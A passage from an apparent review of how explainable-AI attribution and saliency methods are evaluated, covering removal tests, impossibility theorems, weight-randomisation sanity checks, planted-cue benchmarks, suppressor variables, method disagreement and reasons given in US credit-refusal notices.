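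They then blurred the saliency maps of several methods before running the tests. Blurring a map can't add information about the model, because it doesn't use the model. Yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

This casts some doubt on the two methods that did best on ROAR, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. Some of the two methods' advantage may come from the shape of the area they remove. A fairer baseline would remove an area of the same shape from a random place in the picture. Song and colleagues would keep ROAR, but they recommend reporting how blurry each method's maps are along with its score.

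They also prove that an explanation with no information about the model can get a better ROAR result than one that describes the model perfectly. Suppose the correct label for a two-pixel image always equals the first pixel, and the second pixel is random. A bad model uses only the second pixel, and a faithful explanation identifies that pixel. ROAR then removes it and trains a new model, which learns to predict the label from the first pixel with perfect accuracy. An explanation that named the first pixel for every model would get the best possible result.

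### What some attributions can't reveal

Better tests wouldn't help if the explanation lacked the information its reader wanted. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this is the case for some popular methods and common questions. Their theorem covers any attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the model's output for the case minus its average output on a chosen set of comparison cases, called the baseline.
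- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's attribution is the same as it would be for its own function alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) compares methods mainly by such properties, which people often take as a sign of quality.

The theorem also requires that the input in question can vary continuously around its present value, and that part of the baseline lies outside the range of values the question is about. The type of model must be flexible enough to behave in any of the ways under consideration near the case while following straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models, which attributions describe correctly, don't.

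Under these conditions, suppose someone looks only at the attribution and tries to decide between two ways the model might behave near the case, such as whether the score rises or falls as income increases. Let sensitivity be the chance of correctly detecting a rise, and specificity the chance of correctly detecting a fall, each for the model on which the person's rule does worst. The theorem is that, whatever rule the person uses,

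specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Guessing does equally well. A coin toss gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and always answering "it rises" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

Suppose a lender's model scores people on income alone. An applicant scores 0.6 and the average score in the baseline is 0.5, so by completeness her income gets an attribution of 0.1. This attribution doesn't show how her score would change if she earned slightly more, since a raise could increase her score under one model and lower it under another with the same attribution. Two models could also score her and everyone with a similar income identically, yet her income could have an attribution of 0.1 in one and −0.1 in the other because they score people with very different incomes differently.

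A positive attribution therefore doesn't mean that increasing the input would increase the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't mean that the model ignores the input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that made the second inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival.

Under the theorem, SHAP's numbers can still be correct Shapley values and pass the deletion tests. In the loan example, the Shapley values predict the effect of deletions fairly well, with an infidelity of about 0.014, but they can still be useless to an applicant who wants to know whether to ask for a raise.

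The theorem concerns the worst case, so explanation methods may work better on models trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight data sets, training ten networks on each. They asked whether increasing an input would raise the output and whether the model was sensitive to the input at all. Answers based on SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as random guesses in almost every experiment. On tables of data, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, no method did much better than guessing, but the tests treated each pixel as a separate input. People look at highlighted regions, not single pixels, so the image result is less relevant to how they use saliency maps.

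Gradients do well because they describe how the model behaves very close to the case being explained. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient always reveals whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change. The guarantee doesn't extend to larger changes, such as an extra £10,000 of income.

### Later impossibility results

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticises the theorem for relying on complicated models and offering no way forward. It proves that attributions can fail even on extremely simple functions when some inputs are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead of single ones.

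Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach similarly pessimistic conclusions about other kinds of explanation. They start with every model that could have produced the prediction and keep only those that would also have produced the explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original, which roughly means that its models are less able to fit random labels. By this standard, gradients and counterfactual explanations are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree.

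Explanations become informative when the reader knows more about the model, for example that it is a shallow decision tree or that its output can't change too steeply. They can also become informative if the developer guarantees that the same explanation holds for all similar cases. Günther and colleagues doubt that current methods without such additions would satisfy the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions.

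Their definition is demanding, however. An applicant who is truthfully told by a lender that she would have been approved with £5,000 less debt learns something she can use, even if the set of models that fit this fact is as complex as before. The result shows only that one such statement reveals little about the model as a whole.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues point out that someone with a definite question about a model can often answer it by running the model on changed inputs. To find out whether more income would help an applicant, a lender can enter a few higher incomes, leave the rest of the file alone and read the scores. They give a guarantee for the question of whether a model is sensitive to an input. If the tester tries n random values and reports sensitivity only on finding a large enough change in the output, there are no false alarms, and the chance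 of detecting real sensitivity is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where δ is how far the input may move, ε is the size of effect worth detecting and L is the steepest rate at which the output can change. For a 5% change in the input, a 1% effect and L = 1, five queries give a 92% chance of detection.

The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. For ten inputs, such as ten pixels in a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance of success above 90% requires roughly 20,000 queries. An attribution may require at least as many runs of the model. The settings they used for SHAP on tables of data, with 500 combinations of inputs and 100 comparison cases, imply about 50,000 runs for each explanation.

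Direct queries work best for small changes, because a file with a slightly higher income is still ordinary. Large changes can again produce unfamiliar inputs. The tester also needs to know what to ask. A hospital could check each of the 46 features in the pneumonia data this way, and might notice that a history of chest pain lowers the predicted risk. Listing what to check would be much harder for a photograph, because the useful question might be about snow, and no single input represents snow.

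## Testing an explanation method where the right answer is known

Researchers can also test an explanation method on a model they already know something about. They can destroy what the model has learned and check whether the method's explanations change. This test can expose a bad method but can't prove that a method is good. Researchers can also build a model that relies on a particular input and check whether the method identifies that input.

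### Destroying what the model learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a saliency map can't help anyone find a fault in a model if it would look the same for a model that had learned nothing. A network's learning is contained in its weights, the numerical parameters that training sets. Their test replaces the weights with random numbers:

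1. Compute a saliency map for a picture, using the trained network.
2. Randomise the weights of the top layer, which produces the output, and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original. If the method depends on what the network learned, the resemblance should disappear.

They ran the test on a large ImageNet network, randomizing its weights in 17 steps, and on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which draws a coarse map from the features in one of the network's late layers. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and GradCAM maps together, failed because their maps barely changed even when every weight was random.

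After several steps, a person could still make out the bird in the integrated gradients map, and the pixels ranked by the size of their values were still in a similar order to the original. But when the comparison included whether each value was positive or negative, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. The bird remains visible because the method multiplies gradients by the input. A black pixel with a value of zero gets an attribution of zero whatever the gradient is, so the outline of a white digit on a black background stays visible however the weights change.

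In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks until the networks had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. On new pictures, these networks did no better than chance. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as evidence for the network's answer.

### Objections to the test, and its revisions

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures may have caused some of the failures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a correct map for the trained network should highlight it, and a map for a random network might too. The two maps would then look alike even if the method was sensitive to the weights.

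They therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from the first group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but, correctly, only the espresso for the trained one. An edge detector couldn't do this, so the method must be using something the network learned. However, the evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, and it doesn't explain away the original result on ordinary photographs. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, since both plain gradients and guided backpropagation pass on suitable tasks.

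Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the weight-randomisation test conflicts with tests that change the input. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each picture with blurred copies and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients on this measure, but it does much worse when the weights are randomised.

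The randomisation test gives noise a high score. Two maps of unrelated random dots have almost no similarity, so a method that returned random dots would get close to the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may partly explain why they score so well.

The other is that randomising from the top down leaves much of the network intact. The lower layers still respond strongly to the bird and weakly to the sky, and the strong responses tend to dominate the signal through the random layers above. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size. The chance that the weaker group's contribution to a unit above exceeds a positive contribution from the stronger group is at most about 3%, by a theorem in the paper. Some networks also have connections that carry signals past the randomised layers. In these cases the network keeps some of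 its behaviour, so a faithful map should still partly resemble the original.

Binder and colleagues would still use the test to check whether randomisation changes the explanation at all, but they would not use its scores to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, and the original warning about guided backpropagation still applies to tasks where randomisation doesn't change its maps.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two revisions. A "smooth" version averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing them, which removes some of the advantage of noisy methods. The largest gap in similarity between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise accounted for only a small part of it. An "efficient" version randomises the whole network at once and measures

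q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e),

where e is the original map, ê is the map for the random network, and ξ is the entropy of a map's values, or how evenly they spread over their range. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. An edge detector scores zero, and so, on average, does a method that returns random dots, because neither depends on the network. But a method whose map moved from the bird to the sky without becoming more complex would also score zero, although it had plainly responded to the change.

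Researchers still use both the old test and the new ones. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies the efficient version to satellite and aerial images. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applies the original test to a new method and finds that the results depend heavily on the procedure. Randomising from the top down gave correlations with the original map between −0.24 and 0.28, whereas randomising single layers gave correlations as high as 0.92. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, also describes a converse test by Kindermans and colleagues, which shifts the inputs in a way that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so any change in the explanation is an error.

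### Planting a false cue

An explanation map that changes with the network's weights can still be wrong. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal what a network relies on by training networks to rely on a cue they had planted. For example, one network learned to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, with a hospital tag on every training image from the youngest group. For other networks, the cue was stripes or a blurred background. The researchers repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

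They then checked that the planting had worked by adding the cue to pictures that lacked it. If more than 85% of the network's answers switched to the class that went with the cue, they counted the network as relying on the cue. They also trained sound networks, for which fewer than 10% of answers switched for every cue.

When a network relies on a tag in the picture, the correct map marks only the tag. The table shows how similar each method's map was to the correct one, where 1 means identical. It also shows this similarity for sound networks, which ignore the tag, so a high value for them is a false alarm. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture.

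| Method | Hands, network relies on tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation marks the tag more strongly than the other methods do even when the network ignores it, perhaps because printed letters have sharp edges. It would seem the best method if we tested only networks that rely on the tag. With the dog photographs, plain gradients match the "tag" map better for the network that ignores the tag than for the one that relies on it. A benchmark without a sound network would miss this. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

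These results are for pictures that contain the cue, but someone who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at pictures without it. On untagged hand X-rays, the maps from flawed and sound networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. By the researchers' rule of thumb, a similarity below 0.4 is weak, so three methods did produce different maps. But an engineer with only one network has nothing to compare its maps with, and no map can mark a tag that isn't in the picture. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different way of scoring and argues, more optimistically, that some methods may reveal unknown cues.

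Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning that the classifier might use false cues. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
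|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how much the output depends on a concept the user has chosen, such as stripes. Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV's results rejected the flawed model. The other explanations had some use, since people who saw SmoothGrad rated the flawed model one point below the sound one. But their rating of 3 for the flawed model is the middle of the scale and probably wouldn't stop anyone from using it. The snow that revealed the husky classifier's flaw was an easier cue to recognise.

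### Where the right answer comes from

The newer benchmarks differ mainly in how they establish the right answer. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The network has to identify the shape, and the correct map covers only that shape. Some of the shapes are very small, to expose methods that highlight only large areas. The benchmark assumes that a network gains nothing from using the background, because the background is unrelated to the shape.

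*AGOP-IxG* (2026) does something similar for tables of data. In its simplest data set, a known formula computes the label from five inputs, and 15 more inputs are noise. The formula also gives the right attribution for each case, which is how much each of the five inputs contributed. The benchmark scores explanations only for test cases that the networks classified correctly, about 92% in this set and about 85% in two harder ones.

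But when inputs are strongly correlated, a network can get a case right without following the formula. If the formula uses income but the network uses job title, which closely tracks income, an explanation that names job title is faithful to the network but counts as wrong on the benchmark. *XAI-Units* (2025) therefore supplies a model written by hand along with the data, so researchers know how the model uses each input. Nauta and colleagues describe another version, in which researchers train a readable model and apply the explanation method to it as if they couldn't read it.

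*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) also criticizes benchmarks for tabular data that set the right answer without reference to the model. It adds that many of the others work only for certain kinds of explanation method. Handwritten models solve the first problem, but they are not trained, unlike the models people want explained.

### Faithful to the model, misleading about the world

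Even complete knowledge of a model isn't enough to determine which attribution is correct. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two inputs. The label z is either 1 or −1. The first input is z + d, where d is a disturbance unrelated to the label, and the second input is d alone. The best model subtracts the second input from the first, which leaves z. If z = 1 and d = 3, it computes 4 − 3 = 1.

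The second input is a suppressor variable, meaning it improves the prediction but carries no information about the label by itself. If d averages zero, SHAP in its usual form gives the first input 4 and the second input −3. These numbers are faithful to the model, which does subtract 3. But a reader would be wrong to conclude that the second input is evidence against the label.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues describe a more realistic case, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model would use age to adjust the blood pressure reading, and an explanation would then list age as important. A doctor who knew that age was unrelated to the disease might reject a sound model. Similarly, a hiring model could give weight to an applicant's sex to remove the influence of sex from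 another input, and an auditor might read that weight as discrimination.

Whether the second input "matters" in the example depends on what someone wants to know:

| Question about the second input | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the model use it? | Yes, with a weight of −1 |
| Does it predict the label by itself? | No |
| Does the model predict worse without it? | Yes |
| Does the output change if someone edits only this input, from 3 to 5? | Yes, from 1 to 4 − 5 = −1 |
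| Does the output change if the disturbance itself grows from 3 to 5? | No, because both inputs grow and 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Would changing it change the label in the world? | No |

Calling an attribution correct therefore means little without specifying what it should be correct about. The removal tests address the third question, so they don't help here. Removing the second input raises the model's average squared error from zero to the variance of d, so an explanation that assigns importance to this input passes.

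Wilming and colleagues analysed a slightly more general version of the example mathematically and found that LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients and counterfactuals all assign importance to the suppressor. A method called Pattern doesn't, because it measures how each input varies with the model's output. In the example the output is z, and d is unrelated to z, so the second input gets zero. That is the right answer for a scientist looking for signs of a disease, but the wrong one for an engineer who wants to know what happens if the sensor that records d breaks down.

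Readable models have this problem too. A reader can see that the weights are 1 and −1 and still not know whether the second input is evidence about the label or a correction to the first. To tell which, the reader has to know how the data were generated.

### Defining the problem first

Haufe and colleagues conclude that researchers should formally define what an explanation has to achieve before they design a method. Researchers would first find out what users need to know and turn this into a precise problem. They would then design a method, analyse it mathematically and test it on data with known answers. Improvements in other qualities, such as robustness, would come last. Haufe and colleagues criticise LIME's developers for designing the method without ever defining which features it should highlight, so that whatever it highlights counts as important by definition.

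A formal definition can also show that people are asking for something a method can't deliver. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and colleagues on advice for people a model has turned down. Defining the problem as finding the smallest real-world action that would change the decision let those researchers show that solving it generally requires perfect knowledge of how the inputs cause one another. Lenders rarely have that, so the researchers developed methods that need only partial knowledge.

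Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should call an input important only if the input has a statistical association with the label. They present this as a necessary condition for finding faults in models, making scientific discoveries and choosing what to change in the world. The condition rules out suppressors, but it seems to rule out too much. Suppose a disease occurs when a person has exactly one of two gene variants, and each variant is present in half the population, independently of the other. Neither variant alone is associated with the disease, but together they determine it. A method that called either one important would violate the condition, although scientists hope explanations will reveal this kind of interaction. Applying the condition to groups of inputs would fix the gene example, but it would no longer rule out the suppressor, because the two inputs in that example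 are also informative as a group.

This fault doesn't refute the case for definitions. It is easy to find because the condition is precise, unlike a request for "important features". Haufe and colleagues accept that nobody can formally prove that a definition matches what users want, and they recommend that people from several disciplines agree on it.

It is unclear how often suppressors mislead people in practice. Haufe and colleagues write that suppressors occur widely in real data, but *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier simulation study, says their effect on explanations is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

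### From purpose-built models to real ones

A method that finds a planted tag may still miss what a hospital's own model relies on. Haufe and colleagues accept that tests with known answers can only partly validate a method, because no set of invented cases can cover everything that happens in real ones. They consider these tests most useful for exposing failures.

If a method can't find a hospital tag that decides nearly every answer, there is little reason to trust it with a subtler cue. Finding the tag supports the method only for similar cues. Suppose a method finds all 30 tags planted in a test. A method that finds only 90% of such tags would do this about 4% of the time, so this method's true rate for such tags is probably above 90%. The result is almost no evidence that it can find a blurred background, and the methods that marked the tag in the X-rays did poorly on blurred backgrounds.

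Planted cues also tend to be easier to find than natural ones. They are usually confined to one place, and a single cue decides the answer. A real network may combine hundreds of weak signals, some of which have no name. Researchers who study language models face the same difficulty when they audit models with a planted objective or compare sparse autoencoders with random baselines.

One way to narrow the gap is to change as little as possible. Haufe and colleagues mention a benchmark that adds artificial lesions to real brain scans, and *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* recommends simulations with realistic data from the field in question. A hospital could plant several kinds of cue in copies of its own X-rays, train the network design it plans to use, and count how often each explanation method finds the cue and how often it raises a false alarm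 on a sound network. The loan officer needed these two rates to know how much a sensible-looking explanation should reassure her. The hospital's rates would still apply only to the faults it had thought to plant.

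## Whether explanation methods can be compared and ranked

A hospital can test several explanation methods on planted cues to choose one, but that method may not be the best choice for a lender. To produce a ranking that others can rely on, researchers have to run the methods on the same models and data, and score them with measures that agree or with one measure they have a reason to prefer. They also need a random baseline, because the best of five methods may still do no better than chance.

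The methods should also attempt the same task. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) compares two kinds of methods, those that score every input and those that only pick a smallest set of inputs sufficient for the output. It warns that this comparison may be biased, since the second kind doesn't rank the inputs it picks.

### How often methods disagree

Explanation methods need ranking because they can give different explanations of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often run into disagreements between the methods' explanations.

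Almost all the participants thought that the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable, since LIME reports the weights of a simple model and SHAP reports shares of the output. Instead, they compared the top inputs, their order, and whether each counted for or against the output. One participant had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against the same refusal in another.

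Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of agreement. The simplest compares the k most important inputs in two explanations:

feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k.

Rank agreement counts an input only if it has the same position in both lists. Sign agreement requires the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of inputs. One uses rank correlation, and the other uses the share of pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

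In the loan example, measuring each input alone gave the order income, debt, job, while removing each input gave debt, job, income. The top two lists share only debt, so feature agreement is 1/2. Debt is second in one list and first in the other, so rank agreement is 0. Of the three pairs, only debt and job are in the same order in both rankings, so pairwise agreement is 1/3.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on tables, text and images. One of the tables, COMPAS, contains records of criminal defendants, which a neural network used to predict each defendant's risk score from seven inputs. Most of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, meaning that the two methods' rankings of the inputs were closer to opposite than to identical. Disagreement was worse for news sentences, where most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words.

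For images, agreement between methods depended on the size of the parts they scored. LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

As with the loan attributions, some of this disagreement probably comes from methods measuring different things. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with gradients multiplied by the input, but methods from different pairs agreed much less. The first pair measures how steeply the output changes near the case, while the second measures how much each input contributed compared with a starting point.

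Suppose a model adds 3 points of risk for each missed payment and 1 point for each credit card, and an applicant has no missed payments and five cards. Missed payments rank first if features are ranked by slope, since each one adds more points than a card does. It is equally correct to rank features by how much they contributed to this applicant's score, which reverses the order because the cards added 5 points and missed payments added none.

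### How people settle disagreements

In a further study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. In 68% of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When asked which one they would rely on, they chose the version of SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradients times input only 7.0% of the time.

The participants' most common reason, at 33%, was that one method was better in general, for example because it had a better theory or was more recent. Another 32% of reasons were that an explanation matched the participant's intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model.

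Fourteen participants said they had come across disagreements in their own work. Seven settled them with personal rules, such as using a favourite method or the one that was easiest to run. Five had no way of settling them, and two suggested using a measure of faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses, or 12 of the 14, relied on arbitrary rules or gave no solution. The exact percentage means little with so few people, but the finding fits the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, in which people often chose methods for convenience.

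*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, with a setting that controls how much they agree. This may reduce confusion for users, but it doesn't show which explanation of the original model was correct. Methods can agree because they share a fault, so agreement is weak evidence of correctness.

### Rankings from comparison tools

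Several software packages now let researchers score many methods in the same way. Le, Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, found 17 packages with 86 measures between them. Quantus had measures for six of the twelve aspects of quality they looked for, more than any other package, while eight packages covered only one.

Quantus supplies measures but leaves the user to choose which of them to apply, and to which models, data and explanation methods, so it doesn't produce a single ranking. For example, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) picks two of Quantus's faithfulness measures as well suited to tables. Another researcher could defend a different pair and find that a different method ranks first.

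OpenXAI is more of a contest, with a public leaderboard where developers can submit scores. It covers tabular data, such as real data on credit and reoffending, and includes 5,000 synthetic cases with known answers. It uses the six agreement measures from Krishna and colleagues to compare methods with each other, which shows only how far they differ, and to compare a method's explanations with the known answers. The second comparison measures correctness only if the trained model really follows the rule that generated the data.

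M4, a benchmark that Li and colleagues published in 2023, covers only feature attributions and only their faithfulness, for which *Unifying VXAI* counts six measures.

To test whether the packages agree, Le and colleagues took one picture of a handwritten digit and calculated the infidelity of three explanations of it. They used the original code for the measure and three packages, each with its default settings. Lower infidelity is better.

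| Software | Integrated gradients | GradientShap | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |

All four packages rank the methods in the same order, but the gaps between the methods differ. Plain gradients score about 209 times worse than GradientShap in Quantus but only 5% worse in Captum. By default, the packages alter the image in different ways, and the infidelity score depends on those alterations. Le and colleagues advise against comparing values across packages but think that comparisons within one package are still useful. The comparison used only one image, so it can't show whether the order would usually hold.

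An explanation method's score can depend as much on the data as on the software. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on many models for each of two tabular datasets. One of its scores is a rank correlation, for which random attributions get about 0. On California house prices, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71. On wine quality, where the inputs are correlated chemical measurements, they scored 0.29 and 0.31. Both methods still beat chance and LIME stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 0.09 to 0.02. A lender whose model has strongly correlated inputs would learn little from the house-price result about how faithful either method would be on that model.

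*Back to the Baseline* finds that rankings of image explanation methods are highly sensitive to what the tester replaces the removed pixels with. *AGOP-IxG* reports that no attribution method was best under all the conditions in its benchmark. It recommends that automated model-building software show users how faithful each method is on their problem, rather than fix one method for everyone.

Even if these results were stable, an overall ranking would require weighting different qualities. *Unifying VXAI*, the broadest recent review, sorted measures from 362 publications into 41 groups and seven desired properties, including brevity, fidelity to the model, stability under small changes and speed. If the most faithful method were also the slowest, researchers couldn't say whether it was better than a fast, rough one without knowing who would use it.

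### Testing the measures themselves

When measures rank explanation methods differently, researchers can test the measures themselves, as psychologists do with questionnaires. People who score high on one anxiety questionnaire, for example, should usually score high on another. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues applied similar reliability tests to measures for saliency maps. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the measures correlated weakly, and a method at the top of one ranking was often at the bottom of another. Some measures also depended heavily on settings that their inventors had not documented. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* examines the same problem for tabular data.

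*Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends using several different measures and reporting where they disagree. This is better than averaging them. Shanklin and colleagues give these scores for their three attributions of the same output, which we can call P, Q and R:

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
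|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Q | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| R | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The ranking of the attributions depends on which measures we include. If we average each attribution's rank on the three measures, Q comes first with 1.67, followed by R with 2 and P with 2.33. If we leave out sufficiency, all three tie with an average rank of 2.

Measures can agree and still be wrong, just as two scales can both read a kilogram too high. A stricter test is whether a measure scores good explanations higher than bad ones. Shanklin and colleagues mention that Chan and colleagues (2022) compared measures by how often each scored faithful explanations higher than random ones.

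MetaQuantus, which Hedström and others published in 2023, does not need known answers. It checks that a measure's results barely change when the input or model changes slightly, and that they do change when the disruption is large. A measure that fails is unreliable, but one that passes could still track the wrong thing. For example, a measure of how smooth a saliency map is might pass even though it doesn't measure faithfulness.

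### Letting the purpose decide

Shanklin and colleagues doubt that researchers should expect the measures to agree in the first place. They describe a faithfulness measure as three choices: which changed inputs to compare with the original, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. In symbols,

Faith(e) = A[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν,

where e is the explanation, ν is the distribution of comparisons, ω is one comparison, ℓ scores the model's response to it, and A combines the scores. They rewrote eight existing measures in this form without altering how any of them ranks explanations. The table shows five of the eight.

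| Measure | Change to the input | Response that counts in favour | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the selected inputs | The score falls a lot | One comparison |
| AOPC | Replace the top part, then the top two, and so on | The score falls a lot | Average |
| Sufficiency | Remove everything except the selected inputs | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Infidelity | Make random changes of a chosen type | The fall matches the attributions' prediction | Average |
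| Faithfulness correlation | Replace random groups of a fixed size | Larger falls go with larger total attributions | Correlation |

Comprehensiveness and AOPC test for the same response and differ only in the comparisons they use. The framework doesn't cover ROAR, because ROAR changes the model as well as the input.

Shanklin and colleagues think the measures conflict mostly because they test different interpretations of what an explanation claims. They doubt that rival ideas of faithfulness or imprecise measurement explain most of the conflict. All eight measures share a basic idea of faithfulness, since each checks an explanation's claim against the model's behaviour, and they would still give different quantities if calculated perfectly. Shanklin and colleagues argue that testers must justify their choice of claim by the explanation's purpose.

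### Reasons for refusing credit

They test this on a duty that US lenders have had since the 1970s. A lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice giving the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, so the notice has to be faithful. But the lender needn't say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the rules don't prescribe a method for selecting the reasons.

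Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for models that are hard to interpret. It groups related inputs into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses the Shapley value to divide the difference in score among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares.

The lender has to choose the reference profile, and the choice can change the reasons. Suppose a model deducts 1 point for each percent of available credit an applicant uses and adds 5 points for each year of credit history. An applicant uses 60% of her credit and has 3 years of history.

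| Reference profile | Points lost through credit use | Points lost through short history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the cutoff: 50% used, 6 years | 10 | 15 | Short history |
| Comfortably approved: 10% used, 8 years | 50 | 25 | Credit use |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting favours a reference near the cutoff. The notice explains why the lender refused the applicant rather than approved her, and it should help her see where she fell short. One of the two examples in the official interpretation also compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo method allows such a reference, although its illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile on each input.

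This is a good argument, but it doesn't settle the question. The other official example compares the applicant with the average of all applicants, so a lender that did the same would have some support in the rules. Many different profiles also lie near the cutoff, and a lender that picked one with a long history and heavy credit use would get different reasons from a lender that picked one with a short history and light use.

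The setting leaves open how to treat factors that interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short history and high credit use raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit enquiries by 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 equally, so history and credit use get 2 each, and a notice that gives two reasons would list late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

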